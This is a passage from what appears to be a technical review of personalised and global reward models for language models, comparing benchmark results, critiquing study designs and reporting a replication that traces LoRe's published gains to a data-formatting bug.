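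The models were also sensitive to wording. The best model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions of a prompt only 58 percent of the time. Zhou and Li asked Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model, to rank the responses too. It was almost as accurate, at 69.77 percent, but gave the same ranking for all three versions only 16 percent of the time.

Some of the generative models' scores probably understate their ability. Zhou and Li asked the models to judge whether a response was relevant, accurate and useful, but didn't tell them to consider whether its style suited the person's situation. When the models gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10, two responses may often have tied, and the accuracy formula counts a tie as a mistake. These ties are probably why several models scored below 50 percent.

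Nobody knows how often people would pick the intended response either, so it is hard to say how much of the missing 30 points a better model could recover. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality checks, while Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand. They acknowledge that the results might change with text written by people, and that their five dimensions leave out factors such as cultural background.

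A low score on RMGAP is a different failure from not knowing the person. Suppose one person wants a definition of armed robbery for a legal document and another wants one for a class of teenagers. If both type the same short request, a global model ranks the responses the same way for both people, so it has to be wrong for one of them. Once they explain what they need, the prompts differ, and the Bradley-Terry formula allows the same model to prefer a different response for each. A global model could therefore, in principle, score 100 percent on RMGAP. Training it on more prompts in which the situation determines the best style might help and would not require any data about individuals.

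A model that is better at one of these abilities isn't necessarily better at the other. The 7B InternLM2 model scored higher than the largest Skywork model on Personalized RewardBench (71.4 to 68.8 percent) but lower on RMGAP (61.9 to 68.0 percent). A system like Ma and colleagues' planner, which infers what someone wants and adds it to the prompt, needs both an accurate inference and a reward model that uses it.

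## Global against personalised reward models on recorded human choices

Chatbot Arena, PRISM and TL;DR record which response a person chose, whereas the labels in Personalized RewardBench and RMGAP rest on assumptions about which one a person would prefer. Several groups have used the recorded choices to test global and personalised reward models on the same people's held-out choices. In a 2025 comparison by Ryan and colleagues, an ordinary global model beat the personalised models GPO, VPL and PAL by wide margins. But several 2026 papers report personalised models that beat a global one, mostly by a few points.

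### PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues made their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, by filtering Chatbot Arena and PRISM in three steps. They first kept only people with at least five pairs. They then used a small OpenAI model to remove prompts on which reasonable people would not disagree, such as a request to sort seven numbers. Finally, they had five language models judge each remaining pair and dropped the pairs on which all five agreed. This left 1,338 pairs by 131 people from Chatbot Arena, and reduced PRISM from 68,371 pairs by 1,396 people to 16,705 pairs by 723 people (or 720, since the paper gives both figures).

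The last filter selects pairs on which language models disagree, but people don't always disagree on the same pairs. The models may disagree because tastes differ or because the two responses are about equally good, in which case the person might choose differently if asked again. The filter also removes the pairs that are easiest for a global model to predict. Without the filter, a global model predicts 78 to 80 percent of active Chatbot Arena users' choices in *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

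Half of the people in PersonalRewardBench are test users, 89 from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. Ryan and colleagues sorted each person's conversations by time and used the first 50 percent to learn the person's tastes, the next 20 percent for tuning and the last 30 percent for testing. The median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, so a personalised method has three or four to learn from, one or two for tuning and about two for testing.

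### How SynthesizeMe writes a persona

SynthesizeMe starts with no information about the person. A language model reads a prompt and two responses from the person's past, predicts which response the person chose and writes a reason. The system discards the reasons given for wrong predictions. It does this ten times on different random subsets of the person's choices and keeps the set of reasons that best helps the model predict the tuning choices.

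The language model then turns these reasons into a persona, following instructions that Ryan and colleagues had optimised once on other PRISM users. The model goes through the past choices again with the persona in its prompt. The system keeps the most useful of ten sets of worked examples and puts it in the judging model's prompt with the persona.

A correct prediction is weak evidence for the reason given with it, because random guessing would also be right half of the time. The tuning choices are meant to filter out bad reasons, but with only one or two choices, many of the ten sets will tie. The personas do contain some information about their owners. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI system. A language model judged that 56 percent of the best personas strongly matched their owner's statement, compared with 46 to 47 percent when personas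 were paired with a random person's statement.

### The global model's lead

The results below are for methods that use the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no personal information | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 52.8% ± 1.2 |
| The same judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% ± 4.0 | 55.2% ± 1.3 |
| GPO | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 56.5% ± 1.2 |
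| VPL | 54.9% ± 5.7 | 58.2% ± 1.8 |
| PAL | 56.7% ± 5.8 | 54.2% ± 1.7 |
| Global Bradley-Terry model | 68.3% ± 5.5 | 64.3% ± 1.7 |
| Global model with personas | 67.3% ± 5.5 | 63.1% ± 1.7 |
| Global model with personas and examples | 69.7% ± 5.3 | 62.7% ± 1.7 |

Across the three model sizes that Ryan and colleagues tried, the global model scored 68 to 71 percent on Chatbot Arena and 62 to 64 percent on PRISM. The personalised models GPO, VPL and PAL scored 54 to 61 percent on Chatbot Arena and 54 to 58 percent on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena intervals are wide, and at the smallest size PAL's overlaps with the global model's. On PRISM, the global model led by at least 3.4 points at every size.

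Adding personas, with or without examples, changed the global model's accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points. The Chatbot Arena percentages all correspond to a test set of 284 pairs, so the largest gain amounts to four more correct predictions. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that these gains fall within the confidence intervals, and they recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for language models used as judges without further training.

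### Unequal training data

The global model was trained on far more data than the personalised models. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, with 23,025 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. GPO, VPL and PAL need several past choices from each person, so they used the filtered benchmark, which has only 23 training users from Chatbot Arena. At the benchmark's average of ten pairs per person, that is about 235 pairs, or a hundredth of the global model's Chatbot Arena data. Training the global model also adjusted the Llama model itself, whereas GPO and PAL left Llama fixed and trained a small network on top.

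The global model's lead over GPO, VPL and PAL therefore mixes the effect of personalisation with the effects of more data and a more adaptable model. The rows with personas are a better comparison, because the models in them use the same training pairs and base model as the global model. But only 18 percent of the Chatbot Arena training pairs came with a persona, because most people had made too few choices.

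A fair test would start both models from the same base model, update the same parts of it, train on the same choices by the same people and tune both equally hard. The global model should also get the test users' earlier choices, without their names, as it did here. The comparison should then use the held-out pairs on which the two models' predictions differ, which is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

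Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) come much closer to this in *One Adapts to Any*. They used 1,287 people from PRISM, put half of them in the training data and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. Most methods used the same embeddings, taken from an existing Skywork reward model. Averaged over people, the global model was 64.4 percent accurate, VPL 64.3, GPO 64.2, LoRe 63.0 and PAL 61.5. A fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe also reached 64.4 percent.

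GPO and VPL had trailed the global model by six to eight points on PRISM in Ryan and colleagues' test with the 8-billion-parameter model. That gap almost disappeared here, so unequal training probably caused most of it. But none of these personalised methods beat the global model. A global model also led on PRISM in Rezk and colleagues' tests, and others have also had difficulty replicating LoRe's published gains.

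### Personalised models that did better

Four methods from 2026 beat the global models they were compared with in their own papers. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested their method on PersonalRewardBench. The other three are variational reward factorisation (VRF, Lee and colleagues), meta reward modelling (MRM, Cai and colleagues) and PerSPL. All the results below come from human choices, and the results for VRF, MRM and PerSPL are for people whose choices were not in the training data.

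| Method | Dataset | Global model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-GenRM, 8B | Chatbot Arena, filtered | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, 8B | PRISM, filtered | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| VRF | PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| VRF | TL;DR | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| MRM | PRISM | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| MRM | TL;DR | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| PerSPL | Chatbot Arena, active users | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| PerSPL | TL;DR | 64.3% | 70.1% |

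**P-GenRM** is a language model that reads three of a person's past choices, writes a persona and a set of weighted criteria for the current request, and scores each response against those criteria. For one PRISM participant, factual accuracy had a weight of 20 percent when the request was for music, and 25 percent, along with nuance, when it was about moral responsibility. P-GenRM was first trained to imitate analyses by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, whose prompt could include the person's stated preferences. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct predictions and for criteria that covered those preferences, and a last stage focused on hard pairs.

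In their abstract, Zhang, Lin and colleagues report an average gain of about 2.3 percent over the best earlier methods, some of which were personalised. Against the global model of the same size, the gain was 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and about 2 on PRISM. If the two models' errors are independent, the reported standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of about 0 to 11 points for the Chatbot Arena gain and 0.4 to 3.7 for the PRISM gain. Averaging 16 analyses of the person with eight based on similar people raised accuracy further, to 75.9 percent on Chatbot Arena and 68.1 percent on PRISM.

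Some of this gain may not come from personal information, because P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning and learned from a much stronger model, while the global model only produces a score. In one of the paper's experiments, replacing the person's own past choices with those of eight similar people lowered P-GenRM's accuracy from 72.7 to 66.9 percent on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3 to 57.7 percent on PRISM. The person's own choices clearly matter to its predictions, but the drop may overstate their benefit, because other people's choices may be worse than no information. The paper does not include a model with the same training and no past choices, which would measure the benefit more directly. Eldagla and colleagues, who study a different method, compare a person's own reward direction with a global one and with one fitted to a random other person.

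**Variational reward factorisation** starts from the weighted sum of shared reward functions that LoRe and PReF use, and changes how it finds a person's weights. An encoder turns each past choice into a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible tastes. The system combines these distributions, giving more influence to the more certain ones, so the result for the person narrows as choices accumulate. Each shared reward function has its own distribution in the same space, and the person's weight on function $k$ falls with its distance from theirs:

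$$w_{u,k}\;\propto\;e^{-d_{u,k}/\tau},\qquad d_{u,k}=\frac{\lVert\mu_u-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_u-\sigma_k\rVert^2}{D}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of a distribution, $\sigma$ its width, $D$ the number of dimensions and $\tau$ a constant that controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If two functions are at distances of 0.5 and 1.5 and $\tau=1$, their weights are 73 and 27 percent.

VRF also moves its predicted probability closer to 50 percent when the shared functions disagree about a pair. If the preferred response leads by $m$ points on average and the functions' leads have variance $s^2$, VRF replaces $m$ with $m/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$. With a variance of 4, a one-point average lead gives a predicted probability of 65 percent instead of 73.

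Lee and colleagues tested VRF on 1,246 people from PRISM, 40 people from TL;DR and 2,000 simulated people from PersonalLLM. In the most diverse simulated population, VRF was 95.3 percent accurate, 4.9 points higher than the global model's 90.4 percent. The gain was smaller for new human annotators, between 1.4 and 2 points.

All the models in this comparison used a base model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the global one was about 60 percent accurate on PRISM. Cai and colleagues' global model reached 64 percent, as did the 7-billion-parameter one in *PEBS*. The studies used different pairs, but Lee and colleagues' should be easier to predict because they consist of each person's highest- and lowest-rated responses. Lee and colleagues also tried VRF with 8 billion parameters, which reached 61.6 percent, but they report no global model of that size. It is therefore unclear whether VRF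 would beat a strong global model. VRF's lead also depends on the adjustment for disagreement. Without it, VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2 percent, below the global model's.

**Meta reward modelling** learns starting weights that should suit a new person after one small adjustment based on a few of their choices. Training puts extra emphasis on people whose choices the model predicts badly. The best version uses embeddings from a newer Skywork model than the baselines appear to use. With the older embeddings, its gain for new annotators falls from 1.0 to 0.7 points on PRISM and from 1.8 to 1.2 on TL;DR.

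**PerSPL** supplements a person's scarce choices with unlabelled responses. It estimates which of these the person would like or dislike, then trains on the estimates it is confident about as if they were real labels. On Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues used data from 38 people who had each supplied at least 25 comparisons for training, and gave the models 12 choices from each new person. GPO, LoRe and MRM all scored within a point of the global model, while PerSPL beat it by 2.9 points. The result is promising, but the sample was small, with 571 test comparisons in all.

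PerSPL's 5.8-point lead on TL;DR is over a weak global model. That model scored 64.3 percent after training, slightly below the 64.6 percent that the Skywork model scored without training on these annotators. Cai and colleagues' global model reached 67.8 percent under the same protocol, which would cut PerSPL's lead to 2.3 points. PerSPL reached 69.7 percent for new annotators without the unlabelled responses, so those responses added little.

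Across these studies, personalised models usually beat a well-fitted global model on human choices by half a point to three points. P-GenRM's gain on Chatbot Arena is larger but very uncertain.

### How accuracy grows with each person's choices

With Llama's 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, SynthesizeMe's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each extra choice a person supplied, up to 15. Five choices were enough for it to beat the same judge with no personal information. Ryan and colleagues plotted accuracy at each number of choices only for people who had made at least that many, so some of the rise may reflect differences between frequent and occasional users. Accuracy on PRISM did not rise in the same way. Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because participants held so few conversations that extra choices often concern the same topic and add little.

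P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena depended heavily on the number of past choices.

| Past choices | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 64.6% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 72.5% | 1.6 |

With one or two choices, the personalised model did worse than the global model's 67.2 percent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that three choices are the minimum for seeing whether a person is consistent, and they adopted three as their standard setting. An eight-point jump followed by no improvement would be surprising, though, and the standard errors are consistent with a more gradual rise. The figure for three choices is also identical to the paper's main result, so the researchers seem to have compared the settings on the test data, which would slightly exaggerate the accuracy of the setting they picked.

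On PRISM, VRF had its largest advantage over PAL, 1.9 percent, when each new person supplied only one choice. Most of this advantage probably comes from modelling the population better, which a global model could also do. Collecting more choices from each person doesn't always help much. Xu and colleagues simulated annotators by putting different weights on human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. With 50 choices from each new annotator instead of 10, PerSPL's accuracy rose from 65.5 to 66.0 percent.

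These experiments may understate what personalisation could do in a real product. Ryan and colleagues point out that they typically had fewer than 25 pairs per person, while a company could collect data over hundreds of conversations. TL;DR includes annotators who made thousands of choices, but only between summaries. No comparable public dataset covers people's own conversations.

### Differences between people

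Most of these papers report only averages. Ryan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues do not show how accuracy varies from one human annotator to another.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues report accuracy for 50 clusters of PRISM users with similar inferred preferences. When every cluster counts equally, the 70-billion-parameter global model's accuracy drops from 63.4 to 60.6 percent, while P-GenRM's stays at about 65 percent. This is some evidence that the global model is less accurate for people with less common tastes. But the clusters are based on P-GenRM's descriptions of people's preferences, which may favour P-GenRM, and the results don't show how accuracy varies among individuals within a cluster. P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58 to 75 percent across the clusters, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The standard error for a cluster of the median size, 105 pairs,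 would be 4.7 points, so these differences may be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues measured MRM's accuracy on the new PRISM users it predicted worst. Average accuracy was 37.9 percent for the worst tenth, 43.9 percent for the worst fifth and 53.2 percent for the worst half. Earlier methods were less accurate, and Cai and colleagues conclude that these methods struggle with people whose preferences are unusual.

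Chance could produce almost the same figures. In Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, each person had about nine test pairs. If a model had a true accuracy of 65 percent for every person and each had nine independent test pairs, the worst tenth would average 37 percent, the worst fifth 42 percent and the worst half 53 percent. Cai and colleagues may have had a different number of pairs per person, but their results don't establish that anyone's choices are unusually hard to predict. TL;DR is a better test because each annotator has nearly 1,900 test pairs. The worst tenth would score only about two points below the average by chance, so a larger gap would reflect real differences.

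People can also differ in ways that pair accuracy doesn't measure. *PEBS* predicts each PRISM participant's ratings from a global model's scores, using a separate straight line for each person and moving it towards the average line when that person has given few ratings. This reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3 percent, because a line with a positive slope leaves the responses in the same order. Some participants rate more generously or use more of the scale than others, and a model can learn these differences without predicting their choices any better.

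## Tests of whether individual preferences can be recovered at all

When a personalised model beats a global one by half a point to three points, the cause may be better training rather than anything it has learned about individuals. Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), separates these two effects by giving the reward model a shared part and a personal part for each individual, which the researchers can switch off. On Community Alignment and PRISM, the personal part made no measurable difference to accuracy, although RBD did recover individual preferences that the researchers had planted in the data.

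### A shared direction and a personal deviation

RBD starts from an embedding $e(x,y)$, a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing Skywork reward model computes for a prompt and a response. The Skywork model itself stays fixed. A direction is a set of weights, one for each of the 4,096 numbers, and a response's score is the weighted sum. For person $u$ the score is

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_u).$$

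The matrix $V$ holds $K$ directions that everyone shares, like the shared reward functions in LoRe. The list $\bar w$ gives the population's weight on each direction, and $\delta_u$ is the difference between person $u$'s weights and the population's. Multiplying out gives a shared score, $e^{\top}V\bar w$, plus a personal correction, $e^{\top}V\delta_u$.

If the shared score puts one response ahead by 0.4, the predicted probability that the person prefers it is 60 percent. A personal correction of −0.7 puts that response behind by 0.3 and lowers the probability to 43 percent. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a global model, so the resulting change in accuracy measures what personalisation adds. Only pairs where the correction reverses the prediction can contribute to this change.

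Training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss over everyone's choices, plus two penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\,\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2+\lambda_\delta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2 .$$

The first penalty keeps the shared direction from growing too large. The second does the same for the $N$ people's deviations, so that a few odd choices don't produce a large correction. Eldagla and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using choices kept out of both training and testing.

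LoRe gives each person a single list of weights, which mixes what the population shares with what is peculiar to that person. RBD's weights, unlike LoRe's, can also be negative, so one person can reward what another penalises. This freedom also means that many combinations of $V$ and the weights give identical predictions, so researchers can interpret only the combined directions, not individual columns of $V$.

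### Accuracy without the personal terms

Eldagla and colleagues used English-language comparisons from Community Alignment, the dataset with annotators in five countries. They sampled 200 annotators who each had at least 50 usable pairs, with a median of 225, and held out a fifth of the conversation turns for testing.

The Skywork model was 64 percent accurate on the test pairs without further training, and RBD reached 67 percent. Removing RBD's personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a spread of ±0.19 across random seeds and values of $K$. The whole three-point gain therefore came from fitting a better shared direction.

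That spread leaves out some of the chance variation in which people and pairs ended up in the test. If the personal terms reversed the prediction on 5 percent of the roughly 9,000 test pairs, sampling error would be about half a percentage point either way. A true gain of that size could have gone unnoticed, but a gain of two or three points could not.

A strong penalty on the deviations might have produced this result by itself, since it pulls everyone towards the shared direction. Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and the personal terms made no difference at any strength. The terms also didn't help the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

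With $K=1$, the personal term can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the shared direction. The fitted model reversed it in 13 of 1,000 cases (200 people in each of five runs), and these reversals did not improve accuracy. So there was no sign of people whose tastes were consistently opposite to the majority's.

Results were no better for new people. The researchers fitted the shared parts on 140 people, froze those parts, and learned only a personal deviation for each of the other 60.

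| Choices from each new person | Shared direction only | With a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The deviation lowered accuracy slightly at every size, probably because it fitted noise in the choices. The shared direction was still about three points more accurate than the untrained Skywork model for these 60 people, even though it was fitted without their choices.

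On PRISM, with 1,029 people and a median of 15 test pairs each, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than that of another participant chosen at random. The shared direction again outperformed the Skywork model, scoring 63.3 percent to 59.0. But on Community Alignment, PRISM's shared direction scored 59.8 percent, below the Skywork model's 63.6, so it doesn't seem to capture what people like in general.

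### Planting preferences in the data

If a method finds no individual preferences, the people may have none, or the method may be unable to detect them. Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on two populations whose preferences they had set.

For the first, the researchers created 60 simulated people, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. A language model wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, one for the high end and one for the low end of each concept, and all the simulated people judged responses from this same pool. If each person had judged responses written for them, a global model could have scored well just by recognising which responses were meant to please someone. The researchers also held out whole prompts, so that no test response appeared in training.

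Two simulated people preferred opposite responses on 37 percent of the distinct pairs. A single global direction was 52.2 percent accurate, barely better than chance. A person's own direction was 91.1 percent accurate, while another person's direction was about 58 percent accurate.

This test is easier than the number of concepts suggests. With $K=1$, where people can differ only in the sign and strength of one direction, RBD already reached 89 percent accuracy. The simulated people must therefore have fallen largely into two opposed camps. LoRe can't give anybody a negative weight, so it was at chance with one direction but reached 88.8 percent with two. In a related test, RBD matched only about half of the simulated people to their own true direction rather than somebody else's, so its high accuracy didn't mean it had identified each person's tastes.

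For the second test, the researchers altered the embeddings of PRISM's real responses. They picked one direction, removed the existing difference between the chosen and rejected responses along it, and added an artificial difference that pointed one way for one group and the opposite way for another. Each person had 15 pairs of responses. The table gives results for a randomly drawn direction, with the size of the artificial difference measured as a multiple of the typical distance between two responses' embeddings.

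| Strength | Global direction | Personal direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3% | 54.2% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 89.8% |

Directions for confidence and fluency gave almost the same figures. So 15 pairs per person are enough to recover a preference of this kind, which weakens the objection that PRISM has too little data per person to detect any individual preferences.

But the planted preference was very strong. If the difference between two responses were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its size along any one direction would be about 1/64 of its length. The weaker of the two planted preferences was 1/2 of the typical length, or 32 times as large. In real embeddings the difference is spread far from evenly, so this ratio is only a rough guide. Eldagla and colleagues report no results for strengths between zero and this one, so the smallest preference that RBD could detect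 in PRISM is unknown.

The planted preferences were also constructed so that the Skywork model's embeddings could represent them, and the simulated people always chose according to those preferences. The tests therefore show that RBD can find a consistent preference that the embeddings already capture, but not whether the embeddings capture what real people disagree about.

### The LoRe replication

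These results conflict with the published results for LoRe, which uses the same kind of shared directions. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe reached 71.0 percent accuracy for people absent from the training data, using fewer than four examples from each, while the global model reached 61.0 percent. That would be a remarkable gain from so few examples. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, a personalised model with five choices per person did worse than a global one, even though the simulated annotators never contradicted themselves.

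When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released with the LoRe paper, they found an error in how it prepared the data. The code stored the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected response reached the reward model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A model could identify the chosen response in both training and test pairs by looking for the brackets, without learning anything about preferences.

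After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, the same accuracy as the Skywork model without further training. They also discarded 151 conversation turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected response.

They also corrected a second error. LoRe's training can penalise directions that stray from the original reward model's direction, but the released code loaded a column of numbers from an internal layer in place of that direction. The code also uses this "original model" as a baseline, so the baseline was not a reward model either.

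According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that the data-preparation bug had affected the published accuracies. This account is second-hand, and it does not explain why the faulty code produces about 98 percent accuracy when the paper reports 71. Everyone's rejected responses had the same brackets, so a global model trained on the same data should also have learned to spot them, yet the paper's global model reached only 61 percent. The code that produced the published results may have differed from the released version.

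Rezk and colleagues also report that the released code does not reproduce LoRe's PRISM results. They too blame how the dataset was prepared, citing a public report on the code's GitHub page. They wrote their own version of LoRe and trained it with a small Qwen language model. Cai and colleagues' comparison gives a third estimate.

| PRISM, people absent from training | Global model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
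| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Rezk and colleagues | 64.5% | 60.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.4% | 63.0% |

Rezk and colleagues' figure comes from the version of LoRe that alternates between updating the shared directions and the personal weights, as the original did on its more complex datasets. Updating both at once gave 56.5 percent. They did not replicate the method exactly, because they started without a trained reward model and so had to omit the penalty for deviating from one. But all three attempts to repeat the PRISM result, with different code and models, found no advantage for LoRe.

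LoRe may still work where tastes divide sharply. On TL;DR, whose preferences Rezk and colleagues describe as binary and stylistic, LoRe was 82.6 percent accurate and the global model 73.7 percent. On Community Alignment, LoRe memorised its training data. With the corrected code, it predicted 99.5 percent of the training choices but only 61 percent of the test choices, three points below the untrained Skywork model.

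Rezk and colleagues point out that PReF's "PRISM" data does not contain the participants' own choices. PReF needs many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants didn't do, so its designers had GPT-4o-mini simulate 50 users for each of 1,809 pairs. The PReF paper discloses this, but a reader who sees only the dataset's name could easily mistake the results for evidence about people.

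### Scoring people with someone else's model

A simple check, using the model fitted to one person to predict another person's held-out choices, would have exposed the formatting error. If that model does as well as the second person's own model, the method has learned nothing specific to either person. Under the faulty code, the two models would have scored nearly the same, because any person's model could use the brackets to predict choices.

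A personalised model can beat a global one for many reasons unrelated to the person, such as more parameters, a better training procedure, a longer prompt or a step in which it reasons before answering. All of these stay the same when researchers swap in another person's data. Without the swap, or something equivalent, a gain over a global model doesn't show that personal information produced it. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulated population, people's own directions beat other people's by an average of 40 points over four runs. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

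When data are scarce, comparing a person's own direction with another person's is also more sensitive than comparing it with a global model. A direction fitted to 15 choices may predict worse than the global one because of estimation error, but another person's direction contains just as much error. If tastes differ at all, a person's own direction should still predict their choices better than someone else's does. It didn't on PRISM, which is stronger evidence against recoverable individual preferences than a failure to beat the global model.

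The gap between the two scores can overstate the benefit of personalisation. In the noisy 80/20 example, perfect personal models would be 90 percent accurate for everyone. A randomly chosen other person's model would average 82.3 percent, because the two people would be in different groups 32 percent of the time. The gap is 7.7 points, but personalisation gains only 4.8 points over the global model. Members of the larger group would show a gap of 4.8 points even though the global model already predicts their choices as well as any model could.

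Swapping data can also change more than whose tastes the model is given. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* with a language model that sorts news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the same person. Sorting news differs from predicting preferences, but the swap works the same way.

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
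|---|---|
| The person's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other people's articles, same categories and similar text | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| Another person's, chosen for similarity | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random other person's | 69.2% |

Replacing a person's history with a random person's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but having their own history improved accuracy by only 2.3 points over a model trained to work without one. The other 78 percent of the drop was harm from an irrelevant history. Topic also accounted for most of the drop. When the history contained only the six category labels and no article text, the difference between using a person's own labels and a random person's was still 8.7 points. When the replacement history was assembled to match the person's own in category and wording, the difference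 fell to 0.9 points.

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so their past choices differ in topic as well as taste. A large drop after a swap, like the one P-GenRM showed, could therefore come partly from mismatched topics. RBD is less exposed to this problem because the swap changes only a set of weights, not the model's input text.

For people whose data the model had seen in training, Romanova and colleagues found that their own history outperformed a similar person's by 3.2 points. For new people, the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The model may use a familiar history to identify the person, then predict from how their articles were usually classified. A model trained with each person permanently paired with someone else's history was 78.9 percent accurate, almost as accurate as with the right histories.

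They recommend testing on new people, swapping in histories with similar content, and training a separate model that never receives a history. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a similar range of swaps, from single records matched for content to whole profiles, and cautions that even the matched swaps don't isolate the effect of who the person is. For a reward model, the equivalent is to report three accuracies for the same new annotators: one using their own data, one using data from someone who judged similar prompts, and one from a separately trained global model. RBD's test on Community Alignment doesn't train a separate global model, but switches off the personal terms after training. In the news experiment, this kind of shortcut made the benefit of personal data look like 4.8 points instead of 2.3. If it had the same effect on RBD, it would have made a gain easier to find, so it can't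 explain why there was none.

### Why the personal terms added nothing

People may differ too little on these pairs for personalisation to matter. The result is evidence against broad divisions of taste. If the 200 annotators were like the 80/20 population but made mistakes in 30 percent of their choices, perfect personalisation would still raise pooled accuracy by 2.4 points, which the test would have detected.

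The test could easily have missed smaller dissenting groups. If 5 percent of annotators belonged to such a group and personalisation raised accuracy by 12 points for each of them, pooled accuracy would rise by only 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero here. Eldagla and colleagues average over all test pairs and do not give the gain for each person. Restricting the data to English probably also removed most annotators from France, Italy and Brazil, and with them some of the disagreement that Community Alignment was built to record.

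Noise is a less convincing explanation for the lack of any broad division. About 60 percent of each person's pairs, or 135 for the median annotator, were available for training. In the same 80/20 population with 30 percent slips, the groups would disagree on about 40 of these. Someone who knew which pairs those were could correctly place about 99 percent of the smaller group. RBD has to find the division without that knowledge, which is harder, but it can use the choices of all 200 people. Noise could more easily hide tastes unique to one person, because only that person's choices reveal them. Nobody has measured how often Community Alignment's annotators make the same choice when shown a pair again, so we can't tell how much of this individual variation there is to find.

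It is also possible that people differ but RBD can't detect it. RBD can only recombine fixed numbers from one reward model, which was trained to predict preferences without data on whose they were. The refitted last layer in Barreto and colleagues' simulations had a similar limit and gained almost nothing.

A weighted sum is also a limited way to describe someone's preferences. Someone might want short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions, and a single direction can represent this only if the embedding encodes the combination of question type and answer length. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out preferences that are weaker than the planted ones or encoded differently.

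Meta reward modelling and PerSPL also used Skywork reward models and gained one to three points on human choices, so the Skywork models may retain some individual differences that RBD misses. To help show whether these gains depend on the person, the experiments could be repeated with each new person's choices replaced by those of someone else who judged similar prompts. If accuracy stayed the same, the gains would have to come from better modelling of the population, as RBD's did.

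## Whether reward-model accuracy predicts policy accuracy for individuals

A personalised reward model is useful to a person only if it improves the answers that person receives. Most papers on personalisation measure the reward model's accuracy and assume that higher accuracy leads to better answers. Rezk and colleagues tested this assumption in a December 2025 paper, revised in January 2026. They used global and personalised reward models to steer policies on three datasets, and concluded that accuracy predicts policy performance so poorly that developers face a "selection crisis". Their experiments show that some accurate reward models steer policies badly. But each of their main correlations is based on only eight methods, which is too few to distinguish a weak correlation from a fairly strong one.

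### Scoring unfinished text

Rezk and colleagues use the form of reward-guided decoding from *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024). It adds $\lambda$ times each candidate token's reward to the log of the policy's probability for that token, and picks the token with the highest total. If the policy gives one token a probability of 50 percent and another 20 percent, the first token's log probability is higher by $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92. With $\lambda=1$, the method picks the second token over the first only if its reward is more than 0.92 higher.

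The reward model has to score unfinished text here, although its developers trained it on finished responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model may give unfinished text any score, because the Bradley-Terry loss contains only the scores of finished responses. In the paper's extreme example, a reward model scores every unfinished response zero. It could rank finished responses perfectly, but decoding with it would be the same as ordinary decoding until the last token.

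The theorem describes what training permits, but a real network uses the same weights for finished and unfinished text, so its scores for unfinished text might still be sensible. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested this on seven reward models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models ranked responses correctly 84 to 94 percent of the time when given the full text, but only 48 to 60 percent of the time when given the first half.

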